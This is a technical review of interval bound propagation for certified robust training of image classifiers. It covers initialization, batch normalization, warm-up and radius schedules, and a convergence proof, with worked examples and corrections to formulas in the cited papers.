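# Stabilizing interval bound propagation training: initialization, batch normalization, warm-up and perturbation schedules

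## Interval bounds and the loss used in certified training

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. Given a box of possible inputs, it computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. In certified training, researchers compute a loss from these bounds and adjust the weights to reduce it, which produces networks whose robustness is comparatively easy to prove.

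An IBP training step takes little computation, but training tends to diverge or produce a network that gives every input the same answer if it starts at the full box size on a freshly initialized network. Published remedies adjust the random starting weights, batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's outputs), and how fast the box grows, or add loss terms early in training.

### The robustness question

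An image classifier takes a list of pixel values, returns one score, or logit, per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation radius ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. For a given image with a known correct label, the permitted images fill a box centred on the original, with sides of length 2ε. The classifier is robust at that image if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the box. Equivalently, for each wrong class, the minimum over the box of the correct score minus the wrong score must be positive.

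Ordinary training gives almost no robustness of this kind. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a standard network on handwritten digits that classified 99.35% of unperturbed test images correctly. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack reduced this accuracy to 0.37% at radius 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. PGD searches the box by repeatedly moving the image in the direction that raises the loss.

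Adversarial training, which trains on the images that such attacks find, makes attacks much less successful. It does not prove that a network is robust, because a failed attack may have missed an image that the network misclassifies. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts found no misclassification of a handwritten eight at radius 0.1, but an exhaustive solver found an image within that radius that the same network classified as a two.

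Computing the smallest gap exactly is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), so no known method does it quickly for every network. IBP instead computes a lower bound on the gap. The image is provably robust if this bound is positive, but may or may not be robust if it is negative.

### Propagating a box through a network

These networks alternate affine layers with a simple nonlinear function. An affine layer, such as a convolution, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. The nonlinear function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

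Suppose the inputs to an affine layer lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. Write the centre of that box as c = (l + u)/2 and its radius as r = (u − l)/2. Every permitted input is then c + d, where no entry of d exceeds the matching entry of r in size. One output neuron, with weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b₀, takes the value

w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b₀ + (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …).

The bracket is largest when each dⱼ has the same sign as its weight and the full size rⱼ, which gives |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + …. Its smallest value is the negative of that sum. For the whole layer, therefore:

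- new centre = Wc + b
- new radius = |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.

A neuron's interval width, its upper bound minus its lower bound, is twice its radius. Biases shift intervals without widening them. The contributions of weights of opposite sign, which would partly cancel in an ordinary forward pass, add up in the radius.

The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it maps the interval from l to u to the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u). At the first layer, the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε. The calculation takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Gowal and colleagues timed an epoch (one pass through the training data) on a small digit network and found that it took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with PGD-based adversarial training. A competing certified method with a tighter relaxation took two minutes.

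Each ReLU neuron is in one of three states, depending on its input interval. If the interval is entirely above zero, the neuron is active and passes the interval on unchanged. If the interval is entirely below zero, the neuron is inactive and outputs zero for every permitted image, so its output interval has zero width. If the interval crosses zero, the neuron is unstable. A neuron's state depends on the image and the radius as well as the weights.

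A small example shows the whole calculation. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes, A (the correct one) and B:

- before the ReLU, h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8
- after it, z₁ = max(0, h₁) and z₂ = max(0, h₂)
- score A = 2z₁ + z₂ + 0.1 and score B = z₁ + 2z₂.

The input (0.6, 0.3) gives scores of 0.8 for A and 0.5 for B, a correct answer with a gap of 0.3. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the first hidden neuron has centre 0.3 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The second has centre 0.1 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which the ReLU cuts to 0 to 0.3. Score A then lies between 0.3 and 1.4, and score B between 0.1 and 1.1. Subtracting the highest B from the lowest A gives a lower bound on the gap of 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8. Because this bound is negative, it does not prove that the answer stays correct.

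Part of that pessimism is avoidable because the two scores share the same hidden neurons. Subtracting one formula from the other before bounding gives A − B = z₁ − z₂ + 0.1, whose lowest value over the hidden intervals is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1. Gowal and colleagues call this step elision of the last layer.

| | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron, before ReLU | 0.1 to 0.5 (active) | 0.22 to 0.38 (active) |
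| Second hidden neuron, before ReLU | −0.1 to 0.3 (unstable) | 0.02 to 0.18 (active) |
| Bound on the gap, scores bounded separately | −0.8 | −0.18 |
| Bound on the gap, with elision | −0.1 | 0.14 |
| True smallest gap | 0.1 | 0.22 |

At radius 0.1 the network is robust, but IBP cannot show it even with elision. The bound of −0.1 assumes that z₁ is at its lowest while z₂ is at its highest. No input does both, because z₁ falls to 0.1 only at (0.5, 0.4), where z₂ is 0.1, and z₂ reaches 0.3 only at (0.7, 0.4), where z₁ is 0.3. IBP keeps one interval per neuron and discards every relation between neurons. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) describes the same loss of precision geometrically, under its older name, the wrapping effect. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around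 it has sides √2 times as long. Each further layer can repeat this enlargement, and work on initialization starts from the growth of interval widths with depth.

### The certified loss

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores to probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A robust network should minimize the worst value of this loss anywhere in the box. That value is as hard to compute as the smallest gap, so training methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst image an attack has found, which is never above the true worst value. Certified training uses an upper bound on the true worst value, called the certified loss. As *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains, it computes an upper bound on each difference between a wrong score and the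 correct one, then puts those bounds into the ordinary cross-entropy.

With two classes, the cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−gap)), so the example network's losses can be computed from the table. At radius 0.1, the loss is 0.55 on the unperturbed input and 0.64 at the worst permitted input. The certified loss is 0.74 with elision and 1.17 without it.

Gowal and colleagues trained on a mixture:

loss = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (certified loss at radius ε).

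The weight κ (kappa) starts at 1 and falls during training. When ε is zero, the two terms are equal, so the mixture is the ordinary loss for any κ. Gowal and colleagues recommend a final value of 1/2 in the conference paper. In their preprint, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), they tried both 0 and 1/2 and kept the better result. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi, Wang and colleagues dropped the separate ordinary term and trained on the certified loss plus two temporary regularizers. Later methods build on their recipe.

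The interval bound is usually too crude to be useful for an arbitrary network, but training on it can change the weights until it becomes tight. Gowal and colleagues measured how tight it became by verifying their trained networks again with a much stronger method.

### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy, which some papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that a trained network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's answer is proven correct throughout the box. Many papers instead report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy.

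Certified accuracy depends on the verification method. IBP is fast but incomplete, so it fails to certify some robust images. Given enough time, a complete method can determine whether any image is robust, typically by splitting the problem into subcases and bounding each. Gowal and colleagues gave a complete solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a weaker linear method when time ran out, and counted the image as not robust if both failed. On CIFAR-10, this stronger check raised certified accuracy only from 31.56% to 32.04% at radius 8/255, but from 44.12% to 50.02% at 2/255. Shi and colleagues report plain IBP figures, whereas Kaulen and colleagues define certified accuracy by complete verification. Comparisons across papers therefore need some care at the smaller radius, where the choice of verifier alone can change certified accuracy by about six percentage points.

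The usual tests are three collections of labelled images:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in ten classes, at radii between 0.1 and 0.4 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.
- CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The standard radii are 2/255 and 8/255, that is, two or eight steps on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files.
- TinyImageNet holds photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes, at radius 1/255.

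Most comparisons use one network, CNN-7. Shi and colleagues' version has five convolutional layers with 64, 64, 128, 128 and 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, and a final layer that produces the class scores. All hidden layers use ReLU. Gowal and colleagues' large network had the same layer widths, with 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million weights on CIFAR-10.

### The phases of a training run

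A typical run has three phases. During warm-up, the training radius is zero and the network trains on the ordinary loss. During ramp-up, the radius rises to its final value while κ, in methods that use it, falls. The network then trains at the full radius for the rest of the run, usually with learning rate reductions towards the end.

| Run | Warm-up | Ramp-up | Full radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, MNIST (steps) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 48,000 |
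| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (steps) | 5,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, MNIST (epochs) | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Shi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (epochs) | 1 | 80 | 79 |
| Shi and colleagues, TinyImageNet (epochs) | 1 | 20 | 59 |

The 100,000 steps that Gowal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 equal 3,200 epochs, twenty times the 160 that Shi and colleagues used. Gowal and colleagues also increased the perturbation radius linearly, while Shi and colleagues increased it exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that, which keeps the radius small for longer.

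The word "warm-up" has different meanings in different papers, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Gowal and colleagues, like Kaulen and colleagues, use it only for the epochs at radius zero. Shi and colleagues also include the ramp-up, so the "short warmup" in their title is mainly a short ramp-up. From here on, "warm-up" means only the epochs at radius zero.

The final training radius can differ from the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 times the test radius. On MNIST, they used a network trained at radius 0.4 for the test at 0.3. Shi and colleagues found little benefit from the larger training radius on CIFAR-10 and trained at the test radius.

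### Two ways a run fails

Shi and colleagues write that IBP training without a long ramp-up can easily diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution. The loss shows which of these two failures has occurred.

When training diverges, the certified loss grows or swings instead of falling. The formula above implies that when the bound on the gap is a large negative number, the loss is roughly the bound's absolute value. A network whose bound is −1,000 starts with a loss of about 1,000, even if its ordinary loss is small.

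When training collapses, the loss falls and then plateaus. The network's scores no longer depend on the image, so every output interval has width zero and the bounds are tight. With K equally common classes, the best such network gives each class probability 1/K, and its loss is ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 5.30 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The output is constant if all the neurons in one hidden layer are inactive, and IBP training is measurably biased toward inactive neurons. Collapse can even lower the certified loss. In the small example, the certified loss at radius 0.1 was 0.74, while a constant network's would be ln 2, or 0.69.

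A constant network, which gives the same answer for every input, is certifiably robust but useless. On CIFAR-10, it is provably correct on every image of one class and wrong on all the others, so its certified accuracy is about 10%. Gowal and colleagues report a similar result in their preprint for MNIST at radius 0.4, where none of their networks exceeded 11.35% accuracy without a gradual increase of the radius. They do not describe the outputs, but 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits are ones, so a network that always answered "one" would score exactly 11.35%.

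Some failed runs don't fit either description well. Morawiecki and colleagues re-implemented IBP and trained the large network on CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, using the original schedule. Clean accuracy soon reached about 80%, so the output was far from constant, but certified accuracy stayed at zero for more than 100 epochs. On MNIST at radius 0.4, they raised the radius 2.5 times faster than Gowal and colleagues had, and the small network did not converge.

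## How intervals widen in an untrained network, and the initialization derived from it

In an untrained network, the interval bounds in the last layers can be hundreds of thousands of times wider than the input box. Shi and colleagues derived a formula for this growth and used it to find a scale for the initial weights that prevents the growth. But the smaller weights also shrink the network's activations, so the intervals remain just as wide relative to the values they enclose.

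### The difference gain

Suppose a layer's weights are independent draws from a distribution symmetric about zero, as in the usual initializations. The layer's fan-in, n, is the number of inputs to each neuron. For a convolution, n is the kernel area times the number of input channels. E|W| is the mean absolute value of a weight.

The affine layer acts first and multiplies the incoming widths by |W|. Those widths depend only on earlier layers, so they are independent of this layer's weights. On average over the n inputs, therefore:

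mean width after the layer = n × E|W| × mean width before it.

The ReLU then halves the mean width. Reversing the sign of all of one neuron's weights and its bias leaves the neuron's width unchanged, because the width depends only on absolute weights, but it reverses the sign of the centre. The two versions are equally likely, so an interval from l to u is as likely as its mirror image from −u to −l. The ReLU keeps the part of an interval above zero, and the part of the mirror image above zero is as long as the part of the original below zero. The two output widths therefore add up to u − l, and their average is half of that. In the small example network, the interval from −0.1 to 0.3 keeps a width of 0.3 and its mirror image, from −0.3 to 0.1, keeps 0.1. The average is 0.2, half the original width of 0.4.

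Putting the two steps together gives what Shi and colleagues call the difference gain, the factor by which the mean interval width grows between one layer's values before the ReLU and the next layer's:

difference gain = (n/2) × E|W|.

They regard bounds as stable when this factor is close to 1. A much larger factor makes the bounds explode with depth, and a much smaller one makes the signal vanish.

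The formula holds for any perturbation radius and any mix of active, inactive and unstable neurons. It gives the mean over random draws of the weights, so a particular network will deviate a little. Zero padding at the edges of an image also lowers the widths somewhat. The formula doesn't fit the first layer, which has no ReLU before it and so has a gain of n × E|W|, twice what the formula gives.

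### Gains of common initializations

Standard initializations choose the weight scale for the ordinary forward pass, where the n contributions to a neuron have random signs and partly cancel. Their sum grows like √n, so weights of size about 1/√n keep it steady. In the interval calculation, nothing cancels and the sum grows like n, so the same weights widen the intervals by a factor proportional to √n at each layer.

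PyTorch, which these experiments use, by default draws weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Their mean absolute value is 1/(2√n), which makes the gain √n/4. Shi and colleagues label this default "Xavier (uniform)", although the textbook Xavier scheme has larger weights when a layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs. Kaiming initialization uses even larger weights to keep the variance of the ordinary signal constant through ReLU layers. Orthogonal initialization, which Gowal and colleagues used, starts from a random matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1.

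Shi and colleagues measured the gains at four fan-ins in a seven-layer network without batch normalization and averaged them over 100 random draws. In CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, the first convolution (a 3 by 3 kernel on three colour channels) has a fan-in of 27, convolutions with 64 and 128 input channels have fan-ins of 576 and 1,152, and the hidden fully connected layer has a fan-in of 32,768.

| Initialization | Standard deviation of a weight | Gain formula | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
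|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 1/√(3n) | √n/4 | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, normal distribution | 1/√n | √(n/2π) | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Orthogonal | about 1/√n | none given | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, normal distribution | √(2/n) | √(n/π) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Kaiming, uniform | √(2/n) | (√6/4)√n | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
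| IBP initialization | √(2π)/n | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One formula in this table, the gain for uniform Kaiming weights, differs from the published one. Shi and colleagues print (√3/4)√n, which would give 10.4 at fan-in 576, but they measured 14.70. These weights lie between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), so their gain is (√6/4)√n, which agrees with all four measurements to within 1%. The misprint does not affect the measured values.

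The orthogonal gains almost equal those of the normal Xavier weights because a row of n entries with Euclidean norm 1 has a mean square entry of 1/n, which is also the variance of those Xavier weights.

The gains multiply from layer to layer. For the six hidden layers of CNN-7 with PyTorch's default weights, the product is

1.30 × 6.00 × 6.00 × 8.48 × 8.48 × 45.25 ≈ 150,000.

With the first layer counted correctly, the product of the gains is about 300,000. Shi and colleagues report the individual gains but not their product. At radius 8/255, an input interval is 0.063 wide on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, so the mean width in the last hidden layer would be about 19,000. The output layer, with a fan-in of 512, multiplies the widths by another 5.7. The lower bound on the gap between two classes would then be tens of thousands below zero, and the certified loss would start at about that size.

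By the same arithmetic, the radius would have to be tens of thousands of times smaller than 8/255 for the bounds to loosen the gap by only about 1. Training from default weights therefore requires either a very small initial radius or another way to narrow the intervals. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long schedules of earlier work narrowed them indirectly, because hundreds of epochs at slowly growing radii amounted to a compute-intensive search for better starting weights.

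### Setting the gain to one

The alternative is to choose weights whose gain is 1 from the start. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2) × σ√(2/π) equal to 1 gives

σ = √(2π)/n.

Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialization. The standard deviation of its weights scales with 1/n, where n is the fan-in, instead of 1/√n as in the default, so the two differ most, proportionally, in the layers with the most inputs. At a fan-in of 576, the standard deviation is 0.0044, compared with 0.024 for the default. At 32,768, it is 0.000077, compared with 0.0032.

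In a CNN-7 without batch normalization, the mean interval width would now double in the first layer and stay constant after that. At radius 8/255, the bound on each gap would be only about 0.09 below the gap itself, and the certified loss would start near 2.4 instead of in the tens of thousands.

IBP initialization needs a correction for residual networks. A residual connection adds an earlier layer's values to a later layer's, and the lower and upper bounds add in the same way, so the interval widths add too. If both layers have the same mean width, as they do under IBP initialization, the sum is twice as wide. This factor of 2 does not depend on the fan-in, but it compounds with each connection. Three connections in a row widen the intervals eightfold, and ten widen them about a thousandfold. Shi and colleagues remove this factor by halving the weights that follow each residual connection.

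### The cost to the clean signal

A starting loss of 2.4 is close to the 2.30 of a constant network because small weights shrink the clean signal (the values that an unperturbed image produces) much faster than they narrow the intervals.

The variance of the clean signal follows a rule similar to the one for the difference gain. A neuron sums n independent terms, each with a variance equal to the weight variance times the mean square of its input. By the mirror-image argument, the ReLU keeps half the mean square of its inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by (n/2)σ². Kaiming initialization sets this factor to 1. IBP initialization sets σ² to 2π/n², which makes the factor π/n.

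At fan-in 576, each layer thus reduces the clean variance to about 0.5% of its previous value and the standard deviation to 7%. From the first hidden layer of CNN-7 to the sixth, the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 7 million, while the mean interval width stays constant. Without batch normalization, a network with these weights gives almost the same scores for every image.

Shi and colleagues derive the reduced variance and acknowledge that it may harm the early epochs, when the radius is small and certified training is close to ordinary training. They also show that the lower and upper bounds keep a steady variance, so their signal does not vanish with depth. However, their lower limit on this variance comes from the interval widths, which are proportional to the radius, so it provides no guarantee during warm-up, when the radius is zero.

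The growth of interval widths relative to the clean signal follows from the two formulas, although Shi and colleagues do not calculate it. In one layer with normally distributed weights:

- the mean interval width changes by a factor of nσ/√(2π)
- the standard deviation of the clean signal changes by a factor of σ√(n/2).

Dividing the first factor by the second cancels the weight scale σ and gives √(n/π). Every layer therefore widens the intervals relative to the clean signal by √(n/π), regardless of the size of the weights. The Kaiming row for normal weights in the table lists these values, because Kaiming weights hold the clean signal constant and all the relative growth appears in the width. Default weights shrink the clean signal a little and widen the intervals a lot, while IBP initialization keeps the interval width constant and shrinks the clean signal by the full factor of √(n/π).

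Over the six hidden layers of CNN-7, the relative widening compounds to a factor of about 28 million. IBP initialization prevents a huge starting loss, but an interval in the last hidden layer is still millions of times wider than the differences between images.

### Tightness, width and depth

Intervals can be wide because the bounds are loose or because small changes to the input really can move the output that far. In the second case, the bounds are accurate and the network is not robust. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* separates the two cases with a measure called tightness, which is the width of the smallest box that contains all reachable outputs divided by the width of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that almost all of the computed width is an artefact of the method.

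The paper's theory starts with deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices without ReLUs. For two matrices W₁ and W₂, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP computes |W₂||W₁|ε. Contributions along different paths from an input to an output can cancel only in the true radius.

With normally distributed random weights and d neurons in the hidden layer, IBP adds the sizes of d path contributions, a sum proportional to d. The true combined weight is a sum of d terms with random signs, whose typical size is proportional to √d. The ratio of the two mean radii is

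tightness(d) = √π × Γ((d+1)/2) / (d × Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For large d this is close to √(π/(2d)). At width 500, about that of the hidden fully connected layer in CNN-7, it is 0.056, so IBP overestimates the true width about 18 times.

A ReLU layer slightly reduces the effect. For a very small box around an image, about half of the neurons in an untrained network are active and the rest output zero. This halves the number of paths, which raises the tightness by a factor that approaches √2 (about 1.414) as the layer gets wider. In the paper's simulations on MNIST, this factor is 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

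This result agrees with the relative widening calculated above, since multiplying √(π/(2d)) by √2 gives √(π/d), the inverse of √(d/π). In an untrained network, intervals outgrow the clean signal at the same rate as they outgrow the range of outputs the network can reach, because cancellation limits both. However, the tightness result covers only boxes small enough that no neuron is unstable. When training starts at full radius, nearly all neurons are unstable, and the exact loss of tightness may differ.

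Depth has a larger effect than width. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* proves that a linear network with L layers has a tightness of at most tightness(d)^⌊L/2⌋, where d is its smallest hidden width. With seven layers and a smallest hidden width of 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.0002. The actual decline is steeper. Extending the two-layer calculation to more normally distributed layers gives one factor of tightness(d) per hidden layer, so six hidden layers of that width give a tightness of 0.056⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. In untrained versions of CNN-7, with and without ReLUs, the measured tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts.

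None of these formulas contains the variance of the weights, so the paper concludes that no choice of scale, including the one that Shi and colleagues propose, can raise the tightness at initialization. Tightness depends instead on the pattern of signs in the weights. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if, for every input and output, all nonzero contributions along the paths between them have the same sign. With 500 hidden neurons and random signs, the chance of this is 1 in 2⁴⁹⁹ for a single input-output pair. Nonnegative weights would satisfy the condition, but the paper notes that they severely limit what a network can represent.

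Tightness has to come from training instead. The same paper reports tightness for four-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, it was 0.001 at radius 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255, compared with 0.803 and 0.977 after IBP training. The networks had the same design, so the training method evidently accounts for most of the difference.

Depth still affects certified accuracy after training. In the paper's experiments with networks of 3 to 13 layers, trained with IBP at radius 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Extra layers should make the training images easier to fit, so the fall suggests that the additional tightening in deeper networks reduces accuracy.

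### Why batch normalization complicates the picture

The derivation of IBP initialization assumes a network without batch normalization, but Shi and colleagues put batch normalization after every hidden layer. Batch normalization divides both bounds of a neuron by the standard deviation of its clean outputs. With IBP initialization this standard deviation is well below 1, so the division widens the intervals again, as Shi and colleagues point out.

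The arithmetic above suggests that batch normalization reverses almost the whole effect of the initialization. It returns the clean signal to a fixed scale in every hidden layer. Since the intervals widen by at least √(n/π) relative to that signal at any weight scale, they now widen by at least that factor in absolute terms too. Multiplying or dividing all of a layer's weights by ten leaves the normalized output and its bounds practically unchanged. A batch-normalized CNN-7 should therefore start with similar interval widths whichever initialization it uses.

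Shi and colleagues instead measured the logarithm of the ratio of the mean interval width in the last layer to the mean width at the input, using a CNN-7 with full batch normalization on CIFAR-10. The last column is calculated from their figures, assuming the logarithms are natural.

| Epoch | Without IBP initialization | With IBP initialization | Ratio of the widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.29 | 11.56 | 113 |
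| 2 | 15.21 | 12.42 | 16 |
| 3 | 13.08 | 11.97 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 11.90 | 11.24 | 1.9 |

Without IBP initialization, intervals widen about 12 million-fold in epoch 1, roughly as the √(n/π) rule predicts for normalized layers. With it, they widen about 100,000-fold, far less than the rule predicts. The advantage shrinks quickly as training narrows the intervals of the network without IBP initialization, and by epoch 4 it is less than twofold. Shi and colleagues conclude that batch normalization does not cancel the effect of their initialization, and the measurements support this, but they do not explain why the effect survives.

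Part of the gap may come from where they measured the width. In their notation, the recorded width is the one before any batch normalization of the last layer, so it still depends on the scale of that layer's weights. If "last layer" means the hidden fully connected layer, the default gain of 45.25, compared with a gain of 1, would alone account for 3.8 of the observed 4.7 difference in the logarithm. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes untrained weights and training changes the weights during the first epoch.

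Smaller starting weights may also help because training can change their signs sooner. Shi and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.0005, regardless of the gradient's size. In the hidden fully connected layer, that is more than six times the standard deviation of the weights under IBP initialization, but only about a sixth of the standard deviation under the default. With IBP initialization, a few steps could therefore replace almost all of the layer's random signs, which affect tightness.

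Shi and colleagues' test of Kaiming weights fits this explanation at least as well as their own. On CNN-7 with CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 31.93% with Kaiming initialization and 32.99% with the default, a drop they attribute to Kaiming's larger difference gain. But that baseline network had batch normalization after every hidden layer, which removes nearly all of the difference in interval width that the larger weights would cause. Larger weights still change more slowly relative to their size, and they enlarge the scores in the output layer.

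Shi and colleagues suggest that IBP initialization alone, without the warm-up regularizers, may fail to improve certified accuracy because the reduced clean variance harms early training. This explanation has a similar problem, since batch normalization restores that variance in every hidden layer of the networks they compared, so only the output layer has a weaker signal. Varying the weight scale and the learning rate separately could test these explanations, but Shi and colleagues did not do this.

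## What convergence proofs say about the perturbation radius

In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) gave the first proof that gradient descent can reduce the certified loss in IBP training. With high probability, IBP training of a sufficiently wide two-layer network certifies every training image, provided that the perturbation radius is small enough. For larger radii, the guarantee does not hold, however wide the network is.

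### The network and the assumptions

The network has d inputs, one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and a single output:

f(x) = (1/√m) × Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where wᵣ is the weight vector of hidden neuron r and aᵣ is its output weight. There are no biases. The entries of wᵣ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random. Training changes only the hidden weights. The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, so the margin y × f(x) replaces the gap between scores. IBP computes a lower bound u on this margin for each of the n training images, and the certified loss is the sum of ln(1 + e^(−u)) over all of them.

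Wang and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, at a fixed radius ε. They make two assumptions about the data:

- Every pixel lies between ε and 1, and every image has a Euclidean length of at least ξ, a positive constant.
- No permitted perturbation can make two training images parallel, that is, multiples of each other.

The second assumption also covers pairs from the same class. Two images that differ by at most 2ε in every pixel violate it, because their boxes overlap.

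### Unstable neurons in the gradient

To find the lowest possible margin, IBP uses a hidden neuron's lower bound if its output weight favours the correct label and its upper bound if the weight opposes it. The neuron's state then determines whether it receives a gradient from that image.

| State of the neuron | Output weight favours the label | Output weight opposes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Training raises its lower bound | Training reduces its upper bound |
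| Unstable | Contributes zero, no gradient | Training reduces its upper bound |
| Inactive | Contributes zero, no gradient | Contributes zero, no gradient |

An image can therefore lower an unstable neuron's value but never raise it. In ordinary training, whether the neuron receives a gradient depends only on its clean value.

The proof tracks the lower bounds through a Gram matrix H, an n by n table whose entry for images i and j is the inner product of the gradients of their two bounds. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays positive, the loss keeps falling. The argument has three steps:

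1. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of H over random starting weights. The assumption about parallel images makes λ₀ positive, and in a wide network the actual eigenvalue starts at ¾λ₀ or more.
2. Suppose no weight vector moves further than a distance R from its start. A neuron can then switch between having and lacking a gradient only if the relevant bound began within (1 + ε)√d × R of zero. Few bounds begin that close, so the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
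3. The loss must fall far enough to certify every image before any weight vector has moved by R.

The permitted distance is R = cδλ₀/(d^1.5 n²), where c = √(2π)ξ/384 and δ is the accepted probability of failure.

### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, training certifies all n images if

ε < C₁ × δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 n⁴)

and

m ≥ C₂ × (d^1.5 n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − C₃ε d^2.5 n⁴))²,

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ do not depend on n, m or ε. A second limit on ε, roughly proportional to R, is weaker for datasets of realistic size. In words, more training images and more pixels both shrink the permitted radius, and the required width grows without limit as the radius approaches its maximum.

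These formulas follow from the last inequality of the proof. The published theorem has n³ instead of n⁴ in the radius limit, an extra factor of δλ₀ in the width condition, and a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The plus sign would mean that larger radii need narrower networks, but the proof implies the opposite. The lead author's master's thesis, Wang (2022), *Towards Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Improvement of Certified Robust Training*, has the minus sign. Two other steps of the proof omit powers of d, so the true condition is probably somewhat stricter.

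Wang and colleagues also claim that the loss falls exponentially with time t, which they call a linear rate. Their derivation has an inequality in the wrong direction. It takes the sum of the squared slopes of the loss to be at least the sum of their absolute values, but every slope is smaller than 1 in size, so squaring makes the sum smaller. With a single image and a constant H, the loss eventually falls only like 1/t.

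The main conclusion holds without that rate. An uncertified image has a slope of at least ½ in magnitude, so while any image remains uncertified, the total loss falls by at least λ₀/8 per unit time. Since the loss starts at L(0) and cannot drop below zero, there must be a moment before time 8L(0)/λ₀ when all images are certified.

### Why extra width does not permit a larger radius

In the proof, each weight vector moves at a speed of at most n/√m, so the weights of a wider network move less in the same time. In ordinary training, the starting loss does not grow with m, and a wide enough network finishes before its weights have moved by R.

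The certified loss grows with the number of hidden neurons, m. On average, the gap between IBP's worst-case bound on a hidden neuron and its clean value is ε/2 times the sum of that neuron's absolute weights, or about 0.4dε. These gaps add up without cancelling, as in any untrained layer, so summing them over m neurons and dividing by √m puts the bound about 0.4dε√m below the clean margin.

The time needed to certify all images thus grows like √m, which cancels the 1/√m factor in the speed at which the weights move. For large m, the distance the weights may have to travel is proportional to ε and does not depend on the width, so only a smaller ε keeps that distance below R.

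Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST with the digits 2 and 5, training two-layer networks for 70 epochs at a fixed radius. The values below are calculated for the theorem's starting weights and a digit image of typical length, about 9.4.

| Radius | Unstable neurons at the start | Bound below clean margin, width 500 | Bound below clean margin, width 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 7 | 88 |
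| 0.04 | 99% | 280 | 3,500 |

At radius 0.04, the certified training error stayed clearly above zero, at a few per cent on the plot, even with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted in the graphics card's memory. At larger radii, up to 0.2, networks with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons got stuck near 50% error, the level of random guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that λ₀ becomes very small at large radii, but they did not measure it. Their explanation is plausible because H is built from the interval bounds, so λ₀ depends on ε.

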